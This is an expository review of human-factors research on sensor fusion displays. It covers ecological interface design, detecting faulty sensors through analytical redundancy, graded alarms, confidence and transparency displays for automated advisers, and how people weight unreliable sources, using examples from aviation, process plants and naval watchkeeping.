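An operator who can see every reading must still remember how the readings should relate to each other. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen proposed showing those relations on the screen. They criticised the usual practice of giving each sensor its own indicator, because the most important properties of a complex plant often cannot be observed directly. An ecological interface displays the physical laws and limits that connect the measurements. It is meant to let operators handle routine work by practised skill or simple rules, while still giving them the information they need to reason through unforeseen situations.

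Designers describe the system at several levels, from its purpose, through the physical laws that govern it, down to individual pumps, valves and sensors. They then link the levels. An operator can follow a link down to find out how the plant achieves something, or up to find out why a component matters. The links also help operators notice faulty sensors, because a bad reading at the bottom is usually inconsistent with a relation higher up.

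Take a water tank with a meter on the inlet, a meter on the outlet and a level sensor. The inflow reads 10 litres a minute and the outflow 6. If both are right, then:

change in contents = inflow − outflow = 10 − 6 = 4 litres a minute

If inflow exceeds outflow by 4 litres a minute, the surface of a tank with a floor area of half a square metre should rise by 8 mm a minute. If the level reading stays constant instead, the inflow, outflow and level readings can still all look normal on a conventional panel. An ecological display might show the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. The line slants when the tank should be filling, so a slanted line next to an unchanging level is easy to see.

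Each of these sensors measures something different, but their readings can be checked against each other because a physical law connects them. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. The check reveals a discrepancy of 4 litres a minute but not its cause. If only one thing is wrong, there are four main possibilities.

| Possible fault | What is really happening | Extra measurement that would show it | Level reading with the outlet closed | Level reading with both valves closed |
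|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor frozen | The tank is filling at 4 litres a minute | A second level gauge rises | Constant | Constant |
| Inflow meter reads too high | Only 6 litres a minute flow in | A second inflow meter reads 6 | Rises at 6 litres a minute | Constant |
| Outflow meter reads too low | 10 litres a minute flow out | A second outflow meter reads 10 | Rises at 10 litres a minute | Constant |
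| Leak | 4 litres a minute escape | A drain gauge under the tank reads 4 | Rises at 6 litres a minute | Falls at 4 litres a minute |

The last two columns show how an operator could find the fault without new instruments. Closing the outlet distinguishes a frozen level sensor from a bad outflow meter, but a leak and a bad inflow meter still look alike. Closing the inlet as well distinguishes those two, since only a leak makes the level fall. This assumes that the valves seal and that the inflow and the leak stay steady. Software could run the same test, but the operator's advantage is knowing whether it is safe to run, such as whether a boiler downstream can do without water for two minutes.

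### Calculated values that cannot serve as checks

Suppose now that the owner saves money by leaving out the outflow meter. The display still shows an outflow, but the computer calculates it from the other two sensors. If the level sensor has frozen while the tank is really filling at 4 litres a minute, the result is:

calculated outflow = inflow − change in contents = 10 − 0 = 10 litres a minute

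The display now shows 10 litres a minute flowing in, 10 flowing out and a constant level. These figures would balance whatever the sensors read, because the computer used the physical law to calculate the outflow and so cannot use it to check the result. If the tank has room for another 500 litres, it will overflow in about two hours with no sign of trouble on the screen. A leak of 4 litres a minute, or an inflow meter that reads 10 when the real flow is 6, would produce the same display.

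In 1996, the crew of Aeroperú flight 603 checked their altitude against a source that shared the same fault as their instruments. A maintenance worker had left tape over the ports that sensed outside air pressure, so the aircraft's altitude and airspeed readings were wrong. Flying over the sea at night, the pilots asked air traffic control for their altitude. The controller's screen showed the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder, which took its data from the same blocked ports. The aircraft hit the water, and all 70 people on board died. To prevent this mistake, a display can mark calculated or relayed values differently from measured ones and show the operator where each came from.

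### Experiments with faulty and noisy sensors

Bijsterbosch sets out two plausible predictions about how ecological displays would perform with bad data. Operators might spot the bad sensor because its readings break a physical relation shown on the display, or they might mistake a vivid picture of the plant for its actual state.

Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, used a simulated pasteurisation plant to compare an ecological display with a conventional mimic diagram, which draws the equipment and prints the measured values in digits. Sensor failures did not harm steady-state control with either display. The ecological display appeared to help diagnosis when dedicated sensors supplied its higher-level information. When the computer derived that information from measurements taken farther away in the plant, the display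 still helped people detect faults and reason about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, neither display was better for diagnosis or control.

In 2004, Reising and Penelope Sanderson published a comparison of the ecological and conventional displays, each with full and minimal sets of sensors. Of the four combinations, the ecological display with the full set produced the best diagnosis. Reducing the sensors to the minimum worsened diagnosis more with the ecological display than with the conventional one. Diagnosis was then slightly worse with the ecological display, but that difference was not statistically significant.

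The minimal condition is realistic for much of industry. *Pervasive Sensing* (2014), a conference paper that argues for adding sensors to refineries, says builders typically fit process units with only the instruments needed to operate them safely. A company that adds an ecological display to such a plant may get little benefit until it buys more sensors.

Noise seems to be less of a problem. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in selected sensors of DURESS III, a simulation of a plant that pumps and heats water. At every level of noise, participants with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with the other display. They also controlled the plant more steadily, with fewer and shorter swings around the target. A reanalysis of archived experiments, which is not a new replication,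 also found faster and steadier control while participants were learning to use an ecological display. These results don't establish that anyone could identify a frozen or biased sensor, which is a different task from controlling the plant with noisy ones.

In the pasteurisation studies, even the conventional diagram showed the individual measurements, so the comparison tested whether it helps to draw the relations between readings, not whether separate readings are better than a single fused value. An experiment by Burns in 2000 suggests that the same arrangement of information can help one task and hinder another. Participants noticed sensor failures fastest on a display that did little to bring related information together, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately on the most integrated display.

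Bijsterbosch applied the idea to air traffic control, where decisions take minutes or seconds. The simulated screen showed aircraft positions from radar. A second diagram used the positions that aircraft broadcast to mark the speeds and headings that would bring a chosen aircraft too close to another. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, so the diagram showed a false gap and an automated adviser recommended flying through it. Three of the four recommendations in each faulty run were wrong, and participants had 30 seconds to reject each one before the system carried it out.

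All 16 participants could compare the radar picture with the diagram. Eight of them could also click on a danger zone to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. When the traffic followed less orderly routes, the group with these links correctly diagnosed the fault significantly more often. But it did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations, and both groups accepted many of them. Some participants accepted a recommendation because doing so gave them manual control of the aircraft, and they planned to correct the course afterwards. Others noticed an error but thought the aircraft was off to one side, so the advice looked inefficient rather than dangerous.

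Using the links also took time. In one of the two faulty conditions, the group with them responded more slowly and opened significantly more diagrams. Only three of the eight people in that group found the quickest search, which was to click on the zones nearest the recommended course. Two of those three rejected most of the bad advice. None of the 16 participants was a professional controller, and all knew that position errors could occur. A working controller who does not expect an error might do worse with the same display, although training in the quick search might help.

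### Clutter and workload

The main objection to showing separate inputs is that operators already have too much to look at. Six sources for one quantity make 15 pairs to compare, and a plant may measure hundreds of quantities. Gertman warns that fusion can obscure important readings, but also that large amounts of raw data can overwhelm people. They then cycle through the readings and combine them in their heads, and different people may do this very differently. A crew can also become absorbed in one puzzling indication and miss a second problem. Gertman's example is Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which crashed near Miami in 1972 while its crew was occupied with a landing-gear light.

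Some experiments support the objection. Gertman cites a study in which people steering a robot finished sooner and had fewer collisions when a single three-dimensional view combined the video, the map and the robot's position than when each had its own window. Muller (2006), in *Cognitively-Engineered Multisensor Data Fusion Systems for Military Applications*, tested a method of fusing ordinary and infrared images with fighter pilots in simulated combat, and found that it showed promise for identifying targets faster and more accurately. The results were tentative because the study counted differences as significant at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. Muller nevertheless criticises fusion research for treating the user as "little more than an afterthought".

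These studies mostly measured how well people used the information to find a target or a route. A single view is likely to work better for those tasks, but it may still be the worse display when a sensor fails. Layouts also differ in how much effort they demand for the same information. McNamara, Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Does this interface make my sensor look bad*, observe that interfaces that make sense to electrical engineers and test crews can cause anxiety in the people who use them in operations. In an experiment on road traffic management, *ecological interface design the proximity compatibility principle* compared two ecological displays, one of which also followed a principle for grouping information that people need to use together. Participants gathered information faster and finished the whole task sooner with the grouped version.

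Designers can also keep the detail hidden until the sources disagree. In normal flight the crew would see one height. If the altimeters differed by more than a set amount, the display would show both readings, their recent traces and their ages. This removes most of the clutter, but it makes the software responsible for detecting the fault. As with a residual gate, a slow drift could pull the fused height far from the true height before the crew saw anything unusual. The crew would also first see the separate readings in an emergency, when they had little practice in reading them.

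Letting operators open the detail whenever they want reduces this problem, but each look takes time. *Too much, too little or just right* (2004), a paper on how data fusion affects people's grasp of a situation, examines how much of a burden it is for an operator to "drill down" from a fused picture, and whether fusion makes people slower to change their view of what is happening. A small permanent cue would reduce that burden. For example, a thin bar beside the fused height could show the range from the lowest reading to the highest, so that 1,060 m from readings 300 m apart would look different from 1,060 m from readings that nearly agree.

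Some of the effort of checking separate inputs may be worth keeping. In the second experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control*, 30 maritime students diagnosed disturbances with one of two support tools. One tool gave them the correct action directly, and the other gave the same advice only after they entered the values of the symptoms. The students who received the advice directly took more incorrect actions.

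## The case for telling operators how far the system trusts its inputs

Operators cannot constantly check every input, even when they can see them all. Researchers who study trust calibration think software should weight the inputs but also report a confidence estimate for the result, so that operators know when a check is worth the effort.

The proposal draws on a theory of attention described by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which people who supervise machines tend to look where they expect a look to be most valuable. A low-confidence message makes a check more valuable because an error is more likely. A general figure, such as "this system is right 99 per cent of the time", can't show when a check is more valuable, because it stays the same when a sensor fails. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration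 and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, partly blame such figures for operators' trouble deciding, case by case, whether to follow a system's advice.

### Reliability, confidence and transparency

Designers can give operators three kinds of information that are easy to confuse. The reliability of an input is how likely a sensor is to be right. Confidence in the output is how likely the combined result is to be right, such as the probability that the fused height is within 20 m of the true height. Transparency means showing what the system used and how it reached its result, for example by displaying that it gave altimeter A a weight of 0.8 and altimeter B a weight of 0.2.

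Any of these can be high while another is low. If software drops a broken altimeter and still has two good ones, one input is worthless but the output deserves confidence. If the readings of two altimeters with excellent records differ by 300 m, the output deserves little confidence, although neither record has changed. A display can show every weight and still mislead operators, for example when two altimeters have the same fault.

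Tatasciore and colleagues similarly distinguish doubt about inputs from doubt about advice. A message that fog may affect a vehicle's speed in some uncertain way concerns an input, so the user must still work out whether the advice holds, whereas a message that the system is only "somewhat confident" concerns the advice itself. They cite two earlier experiments in which messages about uncertain inputs, shown with the system's reasoning, could help people, for instance by leading them to accept correct advice more often.

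Most experiments on confidence displays test displays of confidence in the output, so they apply only indirectly to sensor fusion, where the operator must also identify the faulty input.

### What a graded alarm adds

The simplest confidence display is an alarm with more than one level. Suppose a monitor tests an altimeter 10,000 times and a fault is present in 1 per cent of cases. The alarm sounds in 95 per cent of the faulty cases and in 5 per cent of the normal ones. That sounds like a good alarm, but normal cases are so much more common that most alarms are false:

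95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 16 per cent

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) call this figure the positive predictive value in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. When it is low, operators comply with alarms less often and may come to ignore even correct ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

Suppose the designer splits the alarm in two. The strong alarm sounds in 80 per cent of faulty cases and 0.5 per cent of normal ones. The weak alarm sounds in 15 per cent of faulty cases and 4.5 per cent of normal ones. The monitor detects the same faults as before.

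| Signal | Faulty cases | Normal cases | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Strong alarm | 80 | about 50 | 62% |
| Weak alarm | 15 | about 446 | 3% |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05% |

Whether the split helps depends on how burdensome a check is. A check is worth making when the chance of a fault, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the burden of checking. Suppose missing one fault is as bad as making 10 checks. An operator with the single alarm should then check every alarm, which takes 590 checks and finds 95 faults. With the graded alarm, the operator should check only the strong level, which takes about 130 checks and finds 80 faults. The operator makes about 460 fewer checks but misses 15 more faults, which is as bad as making 150 checks.

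If missing a fault is as bad as making 1,000 checks, as it might be for an aircraft descending in cloud, the operator should check the weak alarms too. The levels then only help the operator decide what to check first. In this example, grading changes which alarms are worth checking only if missing a fault is between about 1.6 and 31 times as bad as making a check. Grading can also help when alarms arrive faster than anyone can check them.

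The percentages also depend on how common faults are. If the aircraft enters an area where 10 per cent of cases are faulty, the strong alarm is right 95 per cent of the time and the weak one 27 per cent. A display that still showed 3 per cent for the weak alarm would understate the chance of a fault about eightfold.

### Pilots and in-flight icing

Pilots in icing conditions have good reason to want to know when a decision aid may be unreliable. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment with an aid that either described the icing or told the pilot what to do. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave commands or the type of icing was unfamiliar.

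McGuirl and Sarter gave some pilots a graph of the aid's current confidence, which changed from case to case, and told others only its overall reliability. Pilots with the graph made more accurate decisions and were less prone to follow wrong advice. This is the most direct support for confidence displays, since the participants were pilots and the comparison group received the general reliability figure that operators often get.

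However, a common strategy among the pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that this strategy worked well in the experiment. High-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time, but low-confidence advice only 25 per cent. If there are only two possible answers, someone who always accepts high-confidence advice will be right 89 per cent of the time when it is given, and someone who always rejects low-confidence advice will be right 75 per cent of the time, in both cases without looking at the aircraft.

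The pilots may therefore have done better partly because they learned a simple rule, to reject low-confidence advice, and not because low confidence led them to check. The rule would fail with an aid whose low-confidence advice was right 60 per cent of the time, since rejecting it would usually be wrong. It also works poorly with more than two options. For example, a crew that rejects a doubtful height still doesn't know how high the aircraft is.

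### Experiments with graded alarms and advice

When an ordinary alarm is often false, operators may ignore it, which is dangerous, or check it every time, which takes time from other work. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested whether graded alarms would reduce this problem. Participants did another task at the same time, and in some conditions could check the alarms against raw data. Tatasciore and colleagues count the results among the successes for graded alarms, and suggest that the levels helped people estimate how likely a critical event was.

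The rest of the evidence on graded alarms is mixed. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) compared an ordinary alarm with three-stage and four-stage versions. Tatasciore and colleagues cite that experiment as a success, but an earlier paper by Bartlett and McCarley lists it as finding no benefit. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots watch for air traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task similar to flying. A three-level alert was no better than a two-level one.

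Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, examined how well people combine a machine's evidence with their own. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots, which was hard because the split was only 52 to 48 per cent. Before each image, an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time showed them a color. In two experiments, with 40 and 36 participants, it also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In another, with 37 participants, it showed only the color.

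They measured performance with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes two possibilities. It is 0 for guessing and rises as errors of both kinds become rarer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 when it gave the number and by 0.55 when it didn't, so giving the number added no detectable gain.

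The participants ignored a lot of useful information. Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated the ratings, the odds that the aid was right were e³ˣ to 1, where x is the rating. Participants should have followed the aid almost automatically at a rating of 2.14, when the odds were about 600 to 1, and relied mainly on their own eyes at 0.2, when the odds were less than 2 to 1. In the first experiment, they were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the aid. They would have done better by simply copying the aid, and ideal use of both sources would have given about 96 per cent.

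One possible explanation is that nobody had told the participants what the numbers meant as odds. Bartlett and McCarley tested this in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) by trying several formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal expressions of confidence. Performance was similar with all of them. Clearer wording alone seems unlikely to fix the problem, at least for this task.

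More reliable aids do not remove the inefficiency either. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable and reported better discrimination with the two more reliable ones. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a newer experiment with 127 participants, varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. Performance with the aid was consistently below the best possible level, and according to the paper's subtitle, operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. The data date from 2023.

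These results concern judgments about dots and similar displays, mostly by people with no professional stake in the answer. They still weaken the assumption that operators who see a stated confidence will combine it correctly with their own evidence.

### Telling operators how reliable a system is

Some designers give the operator a general reliability figure instead of a new one for each case. Knocton and colleagues tested this with 70 adults who searched sonar images for mines. A detection program marked suspicious places and was right 83 per cent of the time. In one setting, it gave false alarms on 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. In the other, it gave false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. Half the participants knew which setting was in use and what its false-alarm rate was.

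Informed participants trusted the program more, and their willingness to report a mine stayed about the same in both settings. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the program gave more false alarms. But disclosure did not make participants better at distinguishing mines from other objects, so the informed participants' higher trust did not mean they made better decisions. After practice, participants were right 84 per cent of the time without the program and 81 to 82 per cent with it.

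A false-alarm rate is also easy to misread. Half the images in the experiment contained a mine, so 87 per cent of the alarms in the 12 per cent setting were correct. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, about 6 per cent of the same program's alarms would be correct. An operator who knows the false-alarm rate but not how common mines are can't tell how seriously to take an alarm.

People also learn a system's reliability from experience. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined earlier studies and found that operators were more likely to follow alarms without checking when alarms were more often right, and to rely on silence when silence was more often right. They checked more when the automation performed worse. In Schuler's own experiments, participants adjusted their behaviour in response to feedback after each trial, and those with likelihood information adjusted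 only slightly faster. Disclosure may therefore help most with rare faults, because operators get little feedback about them.

*Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022) describes military displays that use pie charts or color density to show how reliably a system has identified a target as friend or enemy. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson studied such displays in a simulated combat task and found that people relied on the system more appropriately when the indicator was part of the symbol for the target's identity than when it was separate. Designers could similarly show an altimeter's reliability on the height reading itself rather than in a separate panel.

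In a study by Fröhlich and colleagues, ten experts in digital construction tools adapted their confidence and reliance to the reliability that the indicators showed, and became more willing to make preliminary decisions. Ten people are too few to show how often the indicators would improve a decision, and greater willingness to decide is useful only if the indicators are right.

Operators can also stop noticing a permanent indicator. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) analysed data from 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the road image themselves. The automatic inspection was 90 per cent reliable in good weather and 50 per cent in bad weather, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. When the weather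 got worse, participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the drone too much.

Other participants also received a warning when they had chosen the automatic inspection at least twice in three checkpoints although they would probably have done better themselves. The warning was a red sign, a falling tone, a written message or a cartoon drone. The warnings significantly changed what people chose, and one of the warned groups discriminated significantly better than the group without warnings. The method works only if the software can detect that it has become less reliable than the person, which it cannot do when the cause is an undetected sensor fault.

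### An experiment on transparency and confidence together

Tatasciore and colleagues tested transparency and confidence in the same experiment, in which 131 university students each completed 200 missions with uncrewed vehicles. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The importance of these qualities varied, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. Its mistakes came from missing a relevant condition, miscalculating its effect, or both.

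Every participant did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The low version showed how much weight the adviser gave each quality. The high version also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each quality, which conditions it had included, and how much each condition had changed the score. A participant could therefore catch an omission by comparing the map with the graph. If the map showed rain on a vehicle's route but the graph did not, the adviser had left the rain out.

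The table gives the main results. The effect size is partial eta squared, for which 0.01 is conventionally small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | No significant effect |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Bias (lower means more agreement) | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
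| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 0.05 |

Transparency improved decisions without slowing them, which partly answers the objection that detailed displays overload people. These figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 82 to 86 per cent. But the gain came from participants accepting more correct advice. They rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice, even though the high-transparency display contained the evidence they needed to find the mistakes. This failure to reject wrong advice matters more than the gain in accuracy for an operator whose job is to notice a bad sensor.

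Other experiments on similar tasks had similar results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling right advice from wrong overall. In another, researchers told participants how reliable the automation was before each set of trials. Transparency helped participants make better use of the less reliable system, but it did not stop them from accepting too much wrong advice from the more reliable one.

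To test the effect of confidence information, the researchers showed 67 of the 131 students a confidence label with each recommendation. The other 64 saw no labels. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90 per cent of the time and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60 per cent of the time, and participants knew these figures. The two labels appeared equally often.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. The average d′ was 1.98 for students with labels and 1.99 for those without. The labels also did not help more when transparency was high, although the researchers had thought a low-confidence label might prompt people to examine the adviser's reasoning.

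The students clearly used the labels, however. They accepted 87 per cent of the adviser's correct advice when it was only somewhat confident and 91 per cent when it was highly confident. They rejected 74 per cent of its wrong advice when it was somewhat confident and 64 per cent when it was highly confident. The effect size was 0.23 for each difference. They also took longer over correct decisions when confidence was low (effect size 0.48) and reported a higher workload (0.28). But their ability to tell good advice from bad did not change significantly. The labels instead shifted their bias (effect size 0.47), making them more sceptical of low-confidence advice and less sceptical of high-confidence advice, whether or not it was correct.

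The second change is more worrying for sensor faults. Students who saw no confidence labels rejected 73 per cent of wrong advice. Those who saw labels rejected 74 per cent when confidence was low, but only 64 per cent when the label read "highly confident". Tatasciore and colleagues did not test how these rates differed from the unlabeled group's, but the pattern suggests that high-confidence labels reassured people more than low-confidence labels alerted them.

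### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the confidence levels could have helped. An ideal decision-maker with a d′ of 2, about the same as the students', would choose correctly in 87.3 per cent of missions if told only that the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time. Perfect use of the two labels would raise that to 88.8 per cent. The possible gain was so small that it is not surprising the researchers found no overall benefit.

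The levels in the icing experiment were much further apart. If both were equally common and there were two possible answers, the same ideal person would improve from 84 to 90 per cent. Designers can do this calculation before they build a display. A label that separates advice that is right 90 per cent of the time from advice that is right 85 per cent will rarely be worth the space.

The stated confidence must also be accurate. In the student experiment it was, because the researchers fixed the percentages in advance. Engineers of a real system have to test it, for example by collecting 1,000 heights that the system gave with 90 per cent confidence and checking whether about 900 were within the stated limits. But a system can pass that test over a year and still report wrong heights with high confidence throughout an hour of spoofing. Tatasciore and colleagues similarly warn that people's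 response to confidence becomes a problem if the automation has missed information or cannot access it.

Results also depend on what operators can do when the system's confidence is low. Bartlett and McCarley's participants could only look at the same ambiguous dots, which they judged correctly less often than the aid did. A crew with a working radio altimeter and a map of the terrain can make a far better check. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) reviews earlier research on explanations of AI systems and similarly concludes that their benefit depends largely on whether they let people verify the output.

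Rehman's own survey of 342 AI users in South Korea illustrates how hard it is to judge such systems by asking people about them. Respondents who trusted an AI system more were more likely to say that their trust matched its performance. But the survey did not measure performance, so they may have been well calibrated or merely confident. A navy that wanted to evaluate a confidence display would need to introduce known faults and count how many its officers caught.

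Lack of time is a less certain explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence levels may help more when people have a second task, because they have less time to verify each piece of advice. That fits Wiczorek and Manzey's results, but Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots also had a second task and gained nothing from a third alert level. In Schuler's experiments, participants with two tasks accepted some loss of accuracy to attend more to tracking. Busy operators will skip some checks whatever the display shows, so a good confidence level could at least help them choose which ones.

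When operators have no time to check a low-confidence output, they can only accept or reject it, so it is understandable that the pilots habitually rejected everything doubtful. A low-confidence message would be more useful if the display also named the input that caused the doubt and offered an alternative. For example, it could show that confidence in the height had fallen because altimeter B disagreed with A, and put the radio altimeter's reading beside them. This would combine all three kinds of information, but the existing experiments do not establish that it would help crews catch more faults.

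## Whether people give unreliable inputs the right weight

An operator who is told which input is doubtful must still decide how much weight to give it. The case for operator control depends on watch officers giving less weight to a source they know is poor. For decades, psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly with simple displays for which they can calculate the best possible weights.

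### How much a poor source can help or harm

Suppose a watch officer has to decide from a noisy display whether a small boat is present. The strength of the evidence varies from look to look, but it is higher on average when a boat is there. The measure d′, which Bartlett and McCarley used for their dot task, is the difference between the average strength with a boat and the average without one, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If a boat is present half the time, an unbiased officer is right 84 per cent of the time with a d′ of 2.0 and 60 per cent of the time with a d′ of 0.5.

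Now suppose the officer has both displays, the good one and the poor one. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, gives the best result that anyone could achieve with two sources whose errors are independent:

ideal d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For sources of 2.0 and 0.5, this is √(4 + 0.25) = 2.06. To reach it, the officer must weight each source in proportion to its d′, so that the poor display counts a quarter as much as the good one. For any other weights w₁ and w₂, the result is:

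d′ = (w₁d′₁ + w₂d′₂) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂²)

| Weight of the poor display, if the good one has a weight of 1 | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 2.00 | 84% |
| 0.25 (ideal) | 2.06 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 84% |
| 1 (equal) | 1.77 | 81% |

Compared with ignoring the poor display, equal weighting lowers the officer's accuracy by three percentage points, while perfect weighting raises it by less than one. If the second display has failed completely (d′ = 0), equal weighting lowers the combined d′ to 1.41, or 76 per cent correct.

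The officer does not need precise weights to avoid this loss. Giving the poor display any weight up to about half that of the good one works at least as well as ignoring it. Equal weighting is harmful only when the poorer source's d′ is less than about 41 per cent of the better one's, or 0.83 here. Two sources with d′ values of 2.0 and 1.5 would give 2.47 with equal weights and 2.50 with ideal ones, a difference too small to notice at sea.

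The independence of the sources' errors matters more. Jones shows that a second source adds less when its errors are correlated with the first's, and that one of equal quality adds nothing if its errors always match. In the officer's case, a correlation of 0.25 between the two displays' errors would reduce the ideal weight of the poor one to zero. The errors of two cameras filming through the same fog could easily be that correlated.

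### Foyle's experiment with two displays

Pilots may one day land in fog using images from infrared cameras, radar and other sensors, and engineers need to know whether merging the images helps. Foyle, in *Sensor Fusion Display Evaluation Using Information Integration Models in Enhanced/Synthetic Vision Applications*, proposed a yardstick for this. If a pilot detects 70 per cent of obstacles with either image alone, and the two images fail independently, then the pilot should detect this share with both:

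0.70 + 0.70 − (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.91

A merged display that raised detection to 80 per cent would achieve less than half of the possible gain. Foyle also recommends testing the same people with the two images side by side, since merging software should do better than a person who combines the images unaided.

Foyle illustrated the method with an experiment published in 1992, in which four people looked for a target using two sensor displays on separate screens. He found combinations of image quality that gave a detection rate of 0.72, corrected for lucky guesses, and compared this with the rate for each display alone. In ten of the eighteen combinations, people did better with both displays than with either one. One participant, for example, reached 0.72 with displays that gave 0.60 and 0.36 separately. The formula predicts 0.74, so this participant used the second display very well.

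The benefit disappeared when the first image was poor. If that image alone gave performance of about 0.30, adding a second image that alone gave 0.60 should have raised performance to 0.72. To reach 0.72, participants needed a second image that would have given 0.80 or 0.90 alone. They would have done better to ignore the poor image, which lowered their performance by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Foyle found that the results could be explained by a simple model in which people gave both displays equal weight, whatever the quality of the images. That model may be right, but detection rates alone do not prove it because, as Jones points out, quite different ways of combining evidence often predict similar performance. Jones adds that some of these, like equal weighting, can leave people worse off than using the better source alone. One is to judge each display separately and report a target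 if either seems to show one. For sources with d′ values of 2.0 and 0.5, and an unbiased judgment of each, this rule gives a combined d′ of about 1.53, which is even lower than equal weighting gives, because every false alarm from the poor display gets through.

Under either explanation, people let the poor display influence their answer too much, but the remedy might differ. Someone who averages the displays too evenly needs help giving the poor one less weight, whereas someone who acts on either display needs to require much stronger evidence from the poor one.

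### Rows of gauges

Experiments with more sources can estimate the weights more directly. If each gauge's value varies at random from trial to trial, researchers can calculate how strongly each one affects the person's answer.

In the Purdue University dissertation *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, Elvers briefly showed people a row of three, six, nine or fifteen gauges. The gauges differed in how far their average reading moved when a signal was present, so some were much more informative than others. With three gauges, people gave more weight to the more informative ones, but adjusted much less than was ideal. With six or more, they weighted all the gauges equally.

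Weighting all gauges equally could noticeably reduce an operator's sensitivity on a crowded panel. Suppose three gauges each have a d′ of 1 and six others have a d′ of 0.25. Ideal weights would give a combined d′ of 1.84, and equal weights would give 1.50. Someone who used only the three good gauges would get 1.73.

In 1996, Montgomery and Sorkin tested whether a display could help people weight inputs by their reliability. Observers saw nine graphical elements and had to decide whether the values came from a signal or from noise alone. Some elements were more variable than others and therefore less reliable. Observers gave the reliable elements slightly more weight. They detected signals best, and came closest to the ideal weights, when the brightness of each element indicated its reliability. In a further experiment that Montgomery published in 1999, people's weights still fell short of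 the ideal even when they knew how variable the sources were.

Brightness may have helped because observers could see how reliable an element was as they read it, without consulting a separate panel or remembering a number. Confidence displays built into a symbol have a similar advantage. But the observers had only a brief task and no other duties, so a controller with hundreds of readings may not benefit as much.

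### Why the senses do better

People weight evidence much better when it comes from their own senses. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had participants judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and touch. When the researchers added noise to the picture, participants relied more on touch, and their weights came close to the inverse-variance rule that engineers use for altimeters. Participants did this without being told how noisy the picture was or being shown a formula.

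People can make this adjustment from one trial to the next. Jones describes experiments in which the relative reliability of two sources changed at random between trials, and both humans and macaque monkeys updated their weights accordingly. They may be able to do this because many neurons respond to the same feature at once. Their responses cluster around one value when the signal is clear and spread out when it is noisy, so the spread could indicate the uncertainty of a single observation. Practice may also help, since the weights improved with repetition in some experiments.

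A number on a screen doesn't show how reliable it is. A reading of 1,300 m from a broken altimeter looks as sharp as a reading of 1,000 m from a working one, because sensor error doesn't blur the display. The operator has to learn about the error from a label, a maintenance note or the instrument's past behaviour, and then deliberately work out how much to discount the reading, a step the senses don't need when they combine evidence.

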